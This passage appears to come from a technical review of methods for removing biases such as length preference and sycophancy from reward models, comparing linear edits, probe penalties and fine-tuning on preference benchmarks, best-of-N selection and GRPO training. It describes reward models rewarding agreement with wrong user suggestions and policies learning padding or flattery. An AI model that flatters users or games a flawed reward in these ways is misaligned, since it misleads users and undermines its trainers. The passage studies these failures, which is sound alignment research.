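The edit reduced harmful agreement by about 6 points on average and helpful agreement by 24. Harmful agreement fell in 17 of the 20 combinations of reward model and dataset, and helpful agreement fell in all 17 of those. Wrong suggestions still succeed 38% of the time on average, so the edit also doesn't make the reward model ignore the user's opinion entirely, a result that might have led a developer to accept the loss of helpful agreement.

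A bonus for agreeing with the user explains why the rates at which a reward model prefers correct and wrong suggestions usually move together. Suppose the model adds 1.5 points to any answer the user suggests. On one question, it would score the correct answer 1 point above the wrong one without the bonus, so a wrong suggestion wins by 0.5. On another, it would score the correct answer 1.2 points below the wrong one, so a correct suggestion wins by 0.3. Cutting the bonus to 0.5 corrects the first result but makes the wrong answer win on the second question. To get both right, the bonus would have to depend on whether the user is right.

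For AllenAI-Llama-8B on the GSM8K questions, helpful agreement fell from 96.3% to 27.6% after the edit, while harmful agreement rose from 75.6% to 88.7%. The bonus for agreement cannot explain this result, because reducing it should never make a wrong suggestion more successful. The edit probably also removed information about correctness, as in the tilted-probe example.

### Whether the activations separate the two kinds of agreement

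A linear edit could reduce only harmful agreement if the final hidden state had a separate direction for it. Fein and colleagues looked for one using iterative nullspace projection (INLP), the method from *Null It Out*. They trained a classifier to distinguish agreement with a wrong suggestion from agreement with a correct one. Its AUC, where 0.5 is chance, was between 0.491 and 0.771. The same kind of classifier detected length with an AUC of at least 0.996 in the four newer reward models.

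The two classifiers are not quite comparable, because the length classifier had to tell long answers from concise ones, while the sycophancy classifier had to tell two kinds of agreement apart, which amounts to judging whether an answer is correct. The low AUC therefore doesn't mean that agreement itself lacks a clear direction. The sycophancy classifier also worked on responses to many different questions at once, whereas a reward model only has to compare answers to the same question, which may be easier.

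The AUCs match the reward models' behaviour fairly well. Skywork-Qwen-8B had the highest AUC (0.771) and the lowest rate of harmful agreement, while DeBERTa had the lowest AUC (0.491) and the highest rate. Evidence from only five reward models is weak, but it fits the idea that the better a reward model can recognise wrong suggestions, the more it resists them.

Removing one direction lowered the AUC for AllenAI-Llama-8B from 0.606 to 0.378, well below chance. Fein and colleagues interpret such values as a sign that several directions encode the property redundantly. The cause could also be the artefact that Johansson described, in which projection makes a left-out example resemble the opposite group.

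### What linear erasure guarantees

INLP removes one direction per round until a newly trained classifier does no better than chance. Its guarantee therefore depends on that last classifier's failure to detect the property, and each round also removes any other information the direction carried. LEACE needs only one step because it makes the group averages equal, which prevents every linear classifier from doing better than chance. For a property that comes in degrees, such as length, LEACE makes the covariance between the property and every entry of the activation zero.

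This guarantee is about statistical association, so LEACE can cost useful information in the same way as BiasReducer's covariance edit. Suppose that in the two-entry example correctness and length have a covariance of 1, and length has a variance of 2. LEACE subtracts from each entry the part that length predicts. The correctness entry becomes correctness − ½ × length, and the length entry becomes zero. With the head (2, 1), the score is then

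2 × (correctness − ½ × length) = 2 × correctness − length

The preference for length has become a penalty, so a long correct answer at (1, 4) scores −2, while a short wrong one at (0, 1) scores −1. Liu and colleagues note that their edit is closely related to LEACE but acts directly on the reward head, without first rescaling the activations so that all directions vary equally. With these numbers, their edit gives the head (1.2, −0.6) from the earlier covariance example. This is 0.6 times (2, −1), so both heads rank every pair of answers the same way.

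Information can also remain in a form that linear classifiers cannot use. Suppose one entry of an activation is +1 if the response agrees with the user and −1 if it disagrees, and another is +1 if the user is right and −1 if the user is wrong. Justified reactions, which are agreeing with a correct user or disagreeing with a mistaken one, are at (1, 1) and (−1, −1). Unjustified reactions are at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). If all four cases are equally common, both groups average (0, 0), so LEACE removes nothing. But the product of the two entries is 1 for justified reactions and −1 for unjustified ones, and a language model's nonlinear layers can compute something close to a product. An edit in a middle layer could therefore fully meet the linear guarantee while later layers still use whether the reaction is justified.

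A linear reward head cannot multiply entries together, but a difference in spread can still affect its rankings, because linear erasure equalises only the average scores and selection depends on the highest ones. For example, suppose that after an edit short responses score +1 or −1 equally often, and long ones +3 or −3. Both groups average zero. In best-of-4 selection from two short and two long responses, a long one wins unless both long ones score −3, so long responses win 75% of the time.

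### Familiar writing styles

The other high-complexity bias is a tendency to give higher or lower scores to text that resembles the output of a particular language model. To measure it, Fein and colleagues computed how probable each response y to a prompt x is under a language model m, adjusted for the size of the response:

s(m) = log P(y | x, under model m) / number of bytes in y

They took this value for model m and subtracted its median over the other models in a panel of ten Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. A high positive difference means the response is more typical of model m than of the others. They then correlated this difference with the reward across 4,800 responses that 24 language models wrote to real user prompts.

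The correlations were weak on average, with a mean size between 0.08 and 0.12 for each reward model, but some were larger. All five reward models gave higher scores to text typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with correlations from 0.18 for DeBERTa to 0.37 for Skywork-Qwen-0.6B. Skywork-Llama-8B gave lower scores to text typical of Llama-2-7B (−0.21), and DeBERTa to text typical of Gemma-2-9B (−0.23). Fein and colleagues estimate that style is associated with about 1% of the variance in reward ranks on average, and with 4% to 16% for the most affected language models.

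A reward model might favour the style of the language model it was built from, but the reported correlations give only limited support for this. Skywork-Qwen-8B had a correlation of only 0.06 with the style of its own base, Qwen3-8B, compared with 0.17 for Llama-3.1-8B. Skywork-Qwen-0.6B had a slightly negative correlation with the style of its own base.

Part of the effect could also be justified. If a capable language model assigns a response a higher probability than weaker models do, the response may be better. Text typical of the tiny Qwen2.5-0.5B correlated negatively with reward in all five reward models, which fits this explanation, although the result for Gemma-2-9B doesn't. Fein and colleagues still found significant correlations when they repeated the analysis with other correlation measures, normalisations and panels, but these checks don't control for response quality.

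Fein and colleagues report no reward edit for style. They argue that a simple global correction cannot work because style depends on the prompt and is entangled with content. This is a prediction, and their own INLP results are partial evidence against it. A linear classifier detected style with AUCs between 0.659 and 0.850, and removing one direction lowered the AUC to about 0.54 in four of the five reward models. Before removal, the classifier detected position, a "low-complexity" bias, no better than style in two reward models. Removing a style direction might still damage the rankings, but no published result shows whether it does.

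### Penalising a probe's reading

An earlier method leaves the reward model's activations and head unchanged and charges a response for how sycophantic it looks. Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, trained a linear classifier on a reward model's activations to distinguish sycophantic responses from others. They used its raw output S as a sycophancy score and subtracted it from the reward R:

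new reward = R − λS

They set λ so that, among responses to the same prompt, the penalty varied three-quarters as much as the original reward.

If the probe takes the final hidden state h as input, its score S is p · h plus a constant, and the penalty is equivalent to replacing the head w with w − λp. Projection instead subtracts α(w · p)p, so the size and sign of the change depend on how the reward model already weights the property. For example, suppose p = (0, 1) and the head is (2, −1), so the reward model already gives lower rewards for the property. Full projection gives (2, 0), but a penalty with λ = 1 gives (2, −2), which doubles the bias. Papadatos and Freedman averaged activations over all the tokens of an open-ended response, so their penalty was not exactly a head edit, but it also subtracts a fixed multiple of the probe's score regardless of the reward model's existing preference.

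They tested the penalty on feedback about poems. A policy commented on each poem three times: once when the user gave no opinion, once when the user said "I really like the poem", and once when the user said "I really dislike the poem". GPT-4 judged which comments were more positive. The "positivity gap" is how often the comment became more positive when the user liked the poem, minus how often the comment became more positive when the user disliked it. A policy that ignores the user's opinion would have a gap near zero, and a completely sycophantic one would have a gap of 100 points.

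In best-of-N selection on 300 poems, using the original UltraRM, a 13-billion-parameter reward model, widened the gap as N rose to 32, while using the penalised reward narrowed it. The penalty therefore worked under optimisation pressure, at least for best-of-N. Papadatos and Freedman noted that probes can be brittle and left the tradeoff between control and performance to future work.

Later work adds a correction that depends on how much the reward model favours the property, and checks general preference accuracy. Fein and colleagues also test whether helpful agreement survives. The poem test cannot measure this, because a user's liking for a poem is hardly evidence that the poem is good, so a policy loses little by ignoring it.

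### Whether the sycophancy results conflict

The two methods that edit the reward head, HARVE and BiasReducer, have both reportedly made progress on sycophancy. In HARVE's benchmark, sycophantic answers are legal answers that agree too closely with the user or omit appropriate caveats. HARVE's edit raised the share of pairs in which the good answer scored higher from 76.8% to 90.2%, averaged over the eight reward models Liu and colleagues tested, and every model improved.

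Much of this gain comes from hedge stripping (the removal of caveats), which is one of the category's three kinds of flaw and was among the edit's targets for every reward model. For GRM-Llama-3.2-3B, accuracy on the whole category rose by 24.8 points. Accuracy on the other two kinds started at 74.3% and 98.6%, so even perfect scores on both would have added only 9 points, and hedge stripping must account for the rest. Fein and colleagues also found that a linear edit can reduce a penalty on hedging.

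For BiasReducer, Liu and colleagues trained two policies with GRPO and had Claude Sonnet 5, an Anthropic model, check 100 responses from each. It counted a response as sycophantic if it flattered the user or endorsed a wrong or unsupported belief. With the original reward, 8% of Qwen3-4B's responses and 11% of Llama-3.2-3B's were sycophantic. With the edited reward, the figures were 4% and 3%. The difference for Qwen3-4B is only four responses, so it could easily be chance.

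The sycophancy edit may not have caused even this improvement, because BiasReducer-M can combine several edits. The test used RM-Mistral-7B, and when Liu and colleagues applied the sycophancy edit alone to that model, its accuracy fell by about 1 point on each of their three benchmarks. For GRM-8B, the same kind of edit raised accuracy by 11.5 points on Arena-StyleConflict, where the worse response is always longer and has at least as much formatting. The direction labelled "sycophancy" evidently also encodes a good deal of information about style.

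| Work | What counts as sycophancy | Would the test reveal a loss of helpful agreement? |
|---|---|---|
| Fein and colleagues | Scoring the user's wrong answer above the right one | Yes |
| HARVE | Aligning too closely with the user, or dropping caveats | No, the sycophantic answer is always the worse one |
| BiasReducer | Flattery, or endorsing a wrong or unsupported belief | No, the judge counts only unwarranted agreement |
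| Papadatos and Freedman | Praising a poem more when the user likes it | No, there is no right answer to agree with |

The results are compatible. Edits and penalties have reduced flattery, missing caveats and one-sided feedback in tests that do not penalize reduced agreement. In the one test where the user is sometimes right, the edit could not reduce harmful agreement without reducing helpful agreement. Liu and colleagues did not run that test on a reward model edited with HARVE or BiasReducer, so it is unknown whether either method would do better.

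## What does an edit cost in preference accuracy, and would retraining do better?

The loss of helpful agreement is one case of an edit removing useful information along with a bias. To look for losses elsewhere, researchers compare preference accuracy before and after the edit on a broad benchmark. Fein and colleagues used RewardBench 2, where guessing gives about 25%. Their five reward models averaged 70.1% without an edit. The average was still 70.1% after they projected out the hedging probe, and 69.3% after they projected out the length probe, the position probes or all the probes together. Individual reward models varied more. The table gives each model's accuracy without an edit, then the change after each edit in percentage points:

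| Reward model | No edit | Length | Position | Hedging | Stated confidence | All probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 26.4% | −2.2 | −2.1 | −2.2 | −2.3 | −0.8 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 69.8% | −0.8 | +0.1 | +0.1 | +0.1 | −1.7 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 85.4% | 0.0 | −0.1 | +0.6 | +0.1 | 0.0 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 79.8% | −1.9 | −0.7 | −0.2 | −0.6 | −1.9 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 89.4% | +0.1 | 0.0 | −0.1 | 0.0 | −0.5 |

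We learn little from DeBERTa, because it barely beats guessing before the edit and so has almost no accuracy to lose. Projecting out all the probes lowers the average accuracy of the other four models from 81.1% to 80.1%. Their largest loss from a single edit is 1.9 points, for AllenAI-Llama-8B with the length probe. The same edit raised that model's accuracy on long correct solutions by 19 points, so a developer might well accept the loss. Small losses can also add up, as with Skywork-Qwen-0.6B, which loses at most 0.8 points with any single edit but 1.7 with all of them.

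### What a five-point margin allows

Fein and colleagues conclude that the edits do not significantly degrade accuracy. They rely on a non-inferiority test, which assumes that an edit lowers accuracy by at least a chosen margin, here 5 percentage points, and checks whether the data rule this out. Every edit passed, but this only means that each one probably lowers accuracy by less than 5 points.

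They chose this margin to match the gap between first and fifth place on the RewardBench 2 leaderboard, which is about 5 points. By this standard, an edit could drop the leading reward model to around fifth place and still count as harmless. For Skywork-Llama-8B, a 5-point loss would raise the error rate from 10.6% to 15.6%, which is nearly 50% more errors.

The observed losses are much smaller than that, but uncertain. For the length edit on AllenAI-Llama-8B, the reported p-value is between 0.001 and 0.01, which implies a standard error of roughly 1.0 to 1.3 points, so the data are compatible with a true loss of 3.5 points. This edit would have failed the test with a margin of 2 points.

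An overall score can also hide a larger loss in one area. On RewardBench 2, a 1.9-point overall drop could come from an 11-point drop in one of the six domains. Fein and colleagues report only overall accuracy after each edit, so their results don't show whether the loss is spread out or concentrated.

### HARVE's gains and losses by subject

Liu and colleagues do break HARVE's results down by subject. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on RM-Bench's Hard setting. The two safety columns separate harmful requests, which a model should refuse, from harmless ones, which it should answer.

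| Reward model | Chat | Code | Maths | Should refuse | Should answer | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | +23.5 | −7.0 | +3.3 | +7.0 | +10.4 | +5.1 |
| InternLM2-1.8B | −4.4 | +12.3 | −1.5 | −2.5 | −5.5 | −0.1 |
| GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | +32.6 | +20.9 | −7.4 | +0.6 | −3.2 | +3.6 |
| Skywork-V2-Llama-3.2-3B | +9.3 | −1.3 | +0.3 | +1.4 | +3.4 | +1.5 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | +37.2 | +24.0 | +22.1 | +5.6 | +24.6 | +20.7 |
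| FsfairX-LLaMA3-8B | +10.6 | +6.7 | +1.4 | +4.2 | +2.3 | +3.9 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | +18.3 | +12.4 | +6.2 | +0.2 | +0.6 | +6.5 |
| InternLM2-20B | +6.2 | −0.3 | −0.9 | +0.2 | +7.4 | +1.1 |

Editing lowered accuracy in 10 of the 40 combinations of reward model and subject. InternLM2-1.8B's overall accuracy barely changed because a large gain on code offset losses on every other subject. GRM-Llama-3.2-3B gained 33 points on chat but lost 7 on mathematics, where it had started at only 36%.

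Most of the benefit is in chat, where the average gain is 16.7 points. In mathematics the average gain is 2.9 points, or 0.2 without RM-Mistral-7B. HARVE's directions come from legal answers written in prose, so they may capture habits of prose that matter less in a calculation. In the Hard setting the correct answer always has the plainer style, so weakening the preference for elaborate style should raise accuracy. Where accuracy falls, the edit probably removed information about correctness or strengthened the preference for elaborate answers in that subject.

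Liu and colleagues write that accuracy on untargeted flaws in RewardHackBench, the benchmark of flawed answers that accompanies HARVE, improved for all eight reward models. Their table, however, shows it falling for three: by 0.4 points for GRM-Llama-3.2-3B, 1.6 for Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B and 1.9 for InternLM2-20B. On one untargeted group, polished answers that contain errors, accuracy fell for four models, by up to 4.7 points, and by an average of 1.1 points across all eight. An edit against stylistic cues might have been expected to improve accuracy on this group.

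Liu and colleagues also give two accounts of how they chose the strength of each edit. When describing their data, they say they used only a development set of 79 legal pairs, and they present the RM-Bench results as out-of-sample. When discussing the results, they say they tried strengths from 0 to 3 and weighed accuracy on the targeted flaws against accuracy on RM-Bench. If the second account is right, the table shows how much accuracy a developer loses by editing when they can check RM-Bench while tuning. A developer with only the legal pairs might choose a stronger edit and lose more accuracy, since strengths that are too high eventually lower accuracy on one benchmark or the other.

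The Hard setting also does not measure general ability, and HARVE has no published result on RewardBench 2 or on a large set of ordinary preference pairs.

### BiasReducer's accuracy budget

BiasReducer sets a limit in advance on how much preference accuracy an edit can lose. Liu and colleagues allow a drop of up to two percentage points, which is a net loss of about 263 of the 13,172 validation pairs. This limit is stricter than a five-point margin, and there are enough pairs to measure a two-point change well.

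The budget is only an upper limit, and Liu and colleagues do not report how much of it each edit used. Their selection rule favours the strongest edit allowed, so edits tend to come close to that limit. They also report no general benchmark that would show whether accuracy falls further on prompts unlike the validation pairs.

A reward model can lose accuracy on ordinary preference data without getting worse, because the labels can share its bias. Suppose that in 10% of pairs the two responses are equally good, and annotators picked the longer one 65% of the time. A reward model that always favours length gets 65% of these pairs right. Without the bias it gets 50% right, so its overall accuracy falls by 1.5 points even though the edit removed nothing useful. That drop would use up three-quarters of the accuracy budget, which can therefore block good edits as well as harmful ones.

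On RM-Bench-Hard, the budget seems to have worked fairly well. With BiasReducer-M, accuracy fell in only 2 of 20 combinations of reward model and subject, by at most 0.9 points. It raised GRM-Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy on mathematics by 2.9 points, whereas HARVE lowered it by 7.4. This comparison is rough because the two papers report different starting accuracies for the same released model (25.7% and 36.2%), so their evaluations must have differed.

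BiasReducer chooses its edits using the unlabelled test responses (a *transductive* setting), which complicates comparison with other methods. A developer scoring a fixed batch of responses can do the same. But in reinforcement learning the responses change as the policy learns, so edits chosen at the start may not suit later responses.

Liu and colleagues choose edits separately for RM-Bench-Hard, Arena-StyleConflict, and each of the seven parts of JudgeBiasBench. One model can therefore have up to nine different edited reward heads, so it has no single figure for general accuracy after editing. Each head meets the budget on the validation pairs, but a head chosen for one benchmark might do badly on another.

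### Fine-tuning against HARVE

The alternative to an edit is to train the reward model further on data that discourage the bias. In the HARVE paper, Liu and colleagues mixed their 157 legal training pairs with 471 or 785 general preference pairs, three or five for each legal pair. They trained with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the original weights fixed and learns small matrices that are added to them.

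Fine-tuning on the larger mixture raised accuracy on the targeted flaws by 7.3 points on average, compared with 24.0 for HARVE, calculated from the results for each model. HARVE had the larger gain on all eight models. On the untargeted flaws, fine-tuning improved every model, by 2.2 points on average, compared with an average gain of 1.0 for HARVE.

There are several signs that the fine-tuning was too weak to be a fair test:

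- **Few, small updates.** Three passes through 942 pairs in batches of 16 come to about 177 updates. The learning rate was 0.000005, and developers often use rates at least ten times higher with LoRA. If Liu and colleagues used Adam, the most common optimizer, each update would change a weight by roughly the learning rate at most, or about 0.0009 over the whole run.
- **Little change in behaviour.** On RM-Bench, the larger mixture moved the accuracy of six of the eight reward models by 0.6 points or less.
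- **More training helped.** Both mixtures contain the same legal pairs, but the one with more general data gave a larger gain on the targeted legal flaws (7.3 points against 5.7). The extra general pairs may have been useful in themselves, but the larger mixture also meant 50% more updates.

Liu and colleagues tuned HARVE's strength for each of the eight models but report a single fine-tuning learning rate for all of them. Where fine-tuning had a strong effect, it came much closer to HARVE. On RM-Mistral-7B, it reached 84.5% on the targeted flaws, compared with HARVE's 90.3%, and 78.6% on the others, compared with 76.5%. It also did better than HARVE on sycophantic answers, with 93.3% against 87.6%.

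The fine-tuning runs also kept the reward head frozen, although the head is the only part that HARVE changes. A closer comparison would train only the head on the same pairs. This would take very little computation, because the final hidden states don't change and can be stored. It would show whether HARVE's formula works better than ordinary training, or whether changing the head is an efficient way to use so few examples.

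### Fine-tuning against BiasReducer

Liu and colleagues compared BiasReducer with two kinds of fine-tuning. The first follows RRM, a 2025 method by Tianqi Liu, Wei Xiong and colleagues that builds additional preferred and rejected pairs from existing preference data. RRM normally trains a reward model from a base language model, but here it was used to further train finished reward models. The second, intervention fine-tuning, uses pairs built around the attributes that BiasReducer edits, such as length and confidence. Both mix the new pairs with the original preference data.

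The table shows average gains across five reward models, in percentage points. The "one fixed edit" column gives the gains from using the same edit on every benchmark, chosen because it did best on the validation pairs. Like the fine-tuned models, this edit doesn't adapt to the test responses.

| Benchmark | RRM-style fine-tuning | Intervention fine-tuning | One fixed edit | BiasReducer-M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
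| RM-Bench-Hard | +4.2 | +2.0 | +6.6 | +8.3 |
| Arena-StyleConflict | +4.8 | +4.2 | +10.1 | +18.0 |
| JudgeBiasBench | +4.6 | +3.5 | +1.0 | +6.9 |

On average, BiasReducer-M beats both kinds of fine-tuning on all three benchmarks. The fixed edit does worse than either on JudgeBiasBench, which covers a wider range of cues, but beats them on the other two. Fine-tuning gave similar average gains on all three benchmarks with one set of weights, while a single edit helped mainly against the kind of bias it targeted. Much of BiasReducer-M's lead on JudgeBiasBench therefore seems to come from choosing new edits for each cue and combining them.

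Even with that advantage, BiasReducer-M did not always score higher than fine-tuning. On JudgeBiasBench, RRM-style fine-tuning reached 77.3% for the 1.7-billion-parameter Skywork model, compared with 75.6% for BiasReducer-M, and 78.4% for GRM-8B, compared with 74.7%. Liu and colleagues don't give the learning rate, number of updates or amount of added data for either kind of fine-tuning, so it's unclear how close these results are to the best that training could achieve. They also don't report how fine-tuning affected accuracy on the validation pairs, so the side effects of the two approaches can't be compared.

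### What training can change that an edit cannot

An edit at the last layer can only reweight what the hidden state already contains. Suppose the relevant part of the hidden state is a single number, the sum of correctness and length. Any reward head must then give both properties the same weight, and projecting out the number removes both. Retraining can change the earlier layers so that they compute correctness alone. In principle, retraining is therefore better suited to biases such as sycophancy, where a last-layer edit also removed useful agreement.

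Some training methods are designed to separate a cue from quality. ODIN (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) separates reward signals during training, and *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) treats debiasing as a problem of learning better representations. Neither HARVE nor BiasReducer was compared with these methods. Fein and colleagues compared their projection with a correction to the finished scores, but not with any form of retraining. The published comparisons between edits and retraining therefore use fairly simple fine-tuning, and they provide little evidence of how edits would perform against training designed for this separation.

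Retraining also has drawbacks. When Singhal and colleagues balanced the WebGPT data by length, their reward model lost most of its accuracy above chance, and curated training data seems to have made the newer reward models penalise long answers. Training can overcorrect, as an edit can, and it is harder to adjust afterwards.

### Data, computation and reversibility

The edits differ greatly in how much data they need. Fein and colleagues reserved 500 to 1,172 examples from each dataset for their hedging probes, and a program can generate most such pairs from a template. HARVE used only 157 training pairs and 79 development pairs, but lawyers and law students had to write or check them. BiasReducer learns its attributes and directions from 53,678 labelled preference pairs, 57 times as many as the larger fine-tuning run in the HARVE paper used, and it also needs the validation pairs and a collection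 of rewrites. A developer without a large preference dataset could not use BiasReducer as described, although once the directions are learned, each new dataset needs only about 100 unlabelled pairs per cue.

HARVE runs the reward model once on each of 314 training responses. The larger fine-tuning run processes 5,652 responses over its three passes, and training on a response takes up to about three times as much compute as scoring it. The edit therefore takes around 50 times less compute. But the saving matters little at this scale, because by a rough estimate, fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model would take only about a quarter of an hour on one modern data-centre GPU. BiasReducer also trains an encoder for 21,000 steps, though the encoder is tiny compared with the reward model, which stays fixed.

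The more useful saving comes when searching for a good setting. Once a developer has stored the final hidden states, testing another edit strength takes only a new dot product for each response, while testing another learning rate takes a new training run. It is therefore practical to measure an edit at many strengths and on many subjects before using it, which would have revealed HARVE's losses on mathematics and code.

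Edits are also easy to undo. The developer keeps a copy of the original reward head, which has at most 6,144 entries in the models HARVE covers, and restores it if needed. LoRA can be reversible too, as long as the developer stores the added matrices separately. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the matrices in HARVE's fine-tuning runs would have about 42 million entries, which is still small enough to keep several versions. A developer can use a single formula to calculate how a head edit changes the score of any stored response, but has to run a fine-tuned model to find out how its scores have changed.

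## Do policies exploit an edited reward model less?

Most of the evidence so far comes from fixed pairs of responses. Optimizing a policy against the reward model favors the highest-scoring responses, and an edit that works on average may fail on those.

Best-of-N selection does not change the policy. If the policy writes a certain response with probability p, best-of-N returns it with probability at most N × p, because the response must appear among the N drafts. With 64 drafts, no response can become more than 64 times as likely. Training has no such limit, and in the earlier example, a length bias of 0.18 points multiplied the odds of the longer response by about 8,100. Training can also lead the policy to responses unlike any that the researchers used to build the edit.

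Few studies have run either test. Fein and colleagues tested only best-of-N, while Liu and colleagues tested BiasReducer with both best-of-N and GRPO. Song and colleagues tested another form of selection, search, and found that adjusted scores led to more correct solutions. The evidence for HARVE consists of accuracy on fixed pairs. Zhang and colleagues claim superior "alignment performance" for SARM, but they mean its RewardBench 2 score, and they don't use SARM to select or train a policy. Malik and colleagues found that RewardBench 2 scores largely fail to predict the quality of a policy trained with PPO.

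### Choosing the best of 64 responses

Fein and colleagues had Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small chat model, write 64 responses to each prompt. For AlpacaEval, they built the length probe from 293 prompts and tested it on 512 others. For GSM8K, they built it from 512 questions and tested it on 807. They then measured the correlation between reward and length among the 64 responses to each prompt.

They also compared the responses that the original and edited reward models selected. On GSM8K, they counted correct answers. On AlpacaEval, they used a length-controlled win rate, which estimates how often a judge would prefer the edited model's choice if the two responses were equally long. A win rate of 50% means the edit made no difference.

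| Reward model | AlpacaEval correlation, before → after | AlpacaEval win rate after edit | GSM8K correlation, before → after | GSM8K accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.168 → 0.005 | 54.4% | 0.297 → −0.005 | 32.8% → 36.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061 → −0.011 | 46.2% | 0.030 → 0.001 | 71.5% → 71.3% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.134 → 0.087 | 51.5% | 0.022 → −0.007 | 68.3% → 68.5% |
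| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.065 → 0.032 | 51.7% | −0.005 → −0.008 | 71.9% → 71.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.088 → 0.041 | 51.8% | −0.024 → −0.013 | 65.8% → 65.7% |

The average absolute correlation fell from 0.10 to 0.04 on AlpacaEval and from 0.076 to 0.007 on GSM8K. The GSM8K correlation for Skywork-Qwen-8B moved very slightly away from zero, although Fein and colleagues write that all five moved toward it.

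Average accuracy on GSM8K rose from 62.1% to 62.8%, but the whole gain came from DeBERTa, which chose about 29 more correct answers out of 807. The other four models' rewards had almost no correlation with length to begin with, even though some of these models had clearly penalised correct solutions that were deliberately lengthened. That bias seems to have little opportunity to affect which of the small policy's ordinary drafts they choose.

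On AlpacaEval, the win rate was above 50% for four of the five reward models. AllenAI-Llama-8B did significantly worse after the edit, although its correlation with length came close to zero. Its earlier slight preference for shorter answers may have been useful with a small policy that tends to produce overly long ones. A lower correlation with length doesn't guarantee better choices.

The gains for the three Skywork models are small, between 1.5 and 1.8 points, though Fein and colleagues report them as highly significant. For Skywork-Llama-8B, the reported significance implies a standard error below 0.45 points, about a fifth of what 512 independent wins and losses would give. An error that small is possible if the two versions of the model often chose the same response. But Fein and colleagues point out that AlpacaEval estimates its length adjustment across all prompts, so the adjustment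 may be wrong for the choice between responses to a single prompt.

In both tests, the probe was built from the same kind of prompts and the same policy as the test responses. The results show that an edit can work on new prompts of a familiar kind. Neither test measured whether a probe built from arithmetic prompts would help select better open-ended answers, or whether it would keep working after training changed the policy's style.

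### Correlation across prompts and within a prompt

Fein and colleagues compared their edit with a 2025 method by Huang and colleagues, which estimates the overall relationship between reward and length and corrects the finished scores for it. On AlpacaEval, this method lowered the average correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 when all prompts were pooled, but the average correlation within prompts rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12.

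For example, suppose one prompt asks for a short definition and another for an essay. The two definitions have 50 and 100 words and both score 1. The two essays have 400 and 450 words and both score 3. Length doesn't affect the reward within either prompt, but across all four responses the reward rises by 0.0056 points per word. Subtracting this trend would make the longer response to each prompt score 0.28 points lower than the shorter one. The correction would remove the overall correlation between length and reward but create a bias against longer responses in best-of-N.

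On GSM8K, Huang and colleagues' method had the opposite effect, and all five reward models ended up favouring longer solutions to the same question. This may be because harder questions have longer solutions and lower scores, so the correction added reward for length. Average accuracy fell from 62.1% to 61.2%. AllenAI-Llama-8B had the largest drop, from 71.5% to 67.9%.

The RewardBench 2 correlations in the section on projection are also pooled across prompts, so the large drop in DeBERTa's pooled correlation is weaker evidence about best-of-N than its drop within prompts.

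### Selection from up to 256 responses

Liu and colleagues tested BiasReducer by using the original and edited versions of RM-Mistral-7B to choose from the same sets of 16, 64 or 256 responses, generated by two policies, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Claude Sonnet 5 rated the quality of each chosen response from 1 to 10 and judged separately whether it was needlessly verbose. The table compares the original reward model with BiasReducer-M, the version that combines several edits.

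| Policy | N | Mean words, original → edited | Judged verbose, original → edited | Quality, original → edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 16 | 246 → 221 | 65% → 55% | 4.84 → 4.97 |
| Qwen3-4B | 64 | 253 → 220 | 64% → 55% | 4.82 → 4.85 |
| Qwen3-4B | 256 | 265 → 228 | 65% → 59% | 4.96 → 4.97 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 16 | 263 → 225 | 70% → 57% | 4.16 → 4.39 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 64 | 263 → 218 | 72% → 57% | 4.54 → 4.58 |
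| Llama-3.2-3B | 256 | 267 → 225 | 74% → 62% | 4.43 → 4.49 |

Responses chosen with the edited reward were 10% to 17% shorter and less often verbose in all six comparisons. Their quality was never lower, though most differences in quality were tiny.

Stronger selection neither erased the benefit nor increased it much. As N rose from 16 to 256, Qwen3-4B's selected responses grew by 19 words with the original reward and by 7 with the edited one. But with the edited reward, the share of responses the judge called verbose rose by 4 or 5 points for both policies. For Qwen3-4B, this reduced the edit's advantage from 10 points to 6. These changes are small enough to be noise, but they could mean that some kinds of padding still raise the edited reward.

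Combining edits did not clearly help here. At N = 256, BiasReducer-S, which applies a single edit, scored higher on quality than BiasReducer-M for both policies (5.10 against 4.97 for Qwen3-4B, and 4.56 against 4.49 for Llama-3.2-3B). Liu and colleagues also write that the edits reduced sycophancy in best-of-N, but they give no figures for this.

### Training with the edited reward

Liu and colleagues then trained both policies with GRPO on prompts from Arena, a site where users compare chatbots. They chose the edits without preference labels and kept them fixed throughout training. The original and edited runs used the same starting policy, prompts, KL penalty and schedule. After 80 rounds, Claude Sonnet 5 judged the policies' responses to 100 new prompts.

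| Policy | Training reward | Quality | Verbose | Sycophantic | Mean words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None (starting policy) | 4.24 | 53% | 6% | 274 |
| Qwen3-4B | Original | 4.29 | 74% | 8% | 331 |
| Qwen3-4B | BiasReducer-M | 4.53 | 58% | 4% | 285 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | None (starting policy) | 3.85 | 66% | 6% | 301 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Original | 4.02 | 70% | 11% | 318 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | BiasReducer-M | 4.01 | 55% | 3% | 291 |

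Training on the original reward made Qwen3-4B's responses 57 words longer but barely changed their quality. Training on the edited reward made them only 11 words longer. Llama-3.2-3B's responses grew by 17 words with the original reward and shrank by 10 with the edited one. These results are the most direct evidence so far that an edit can prevent a policy from learning unwanted behavior, and the word counts don't depend on an AI judge.

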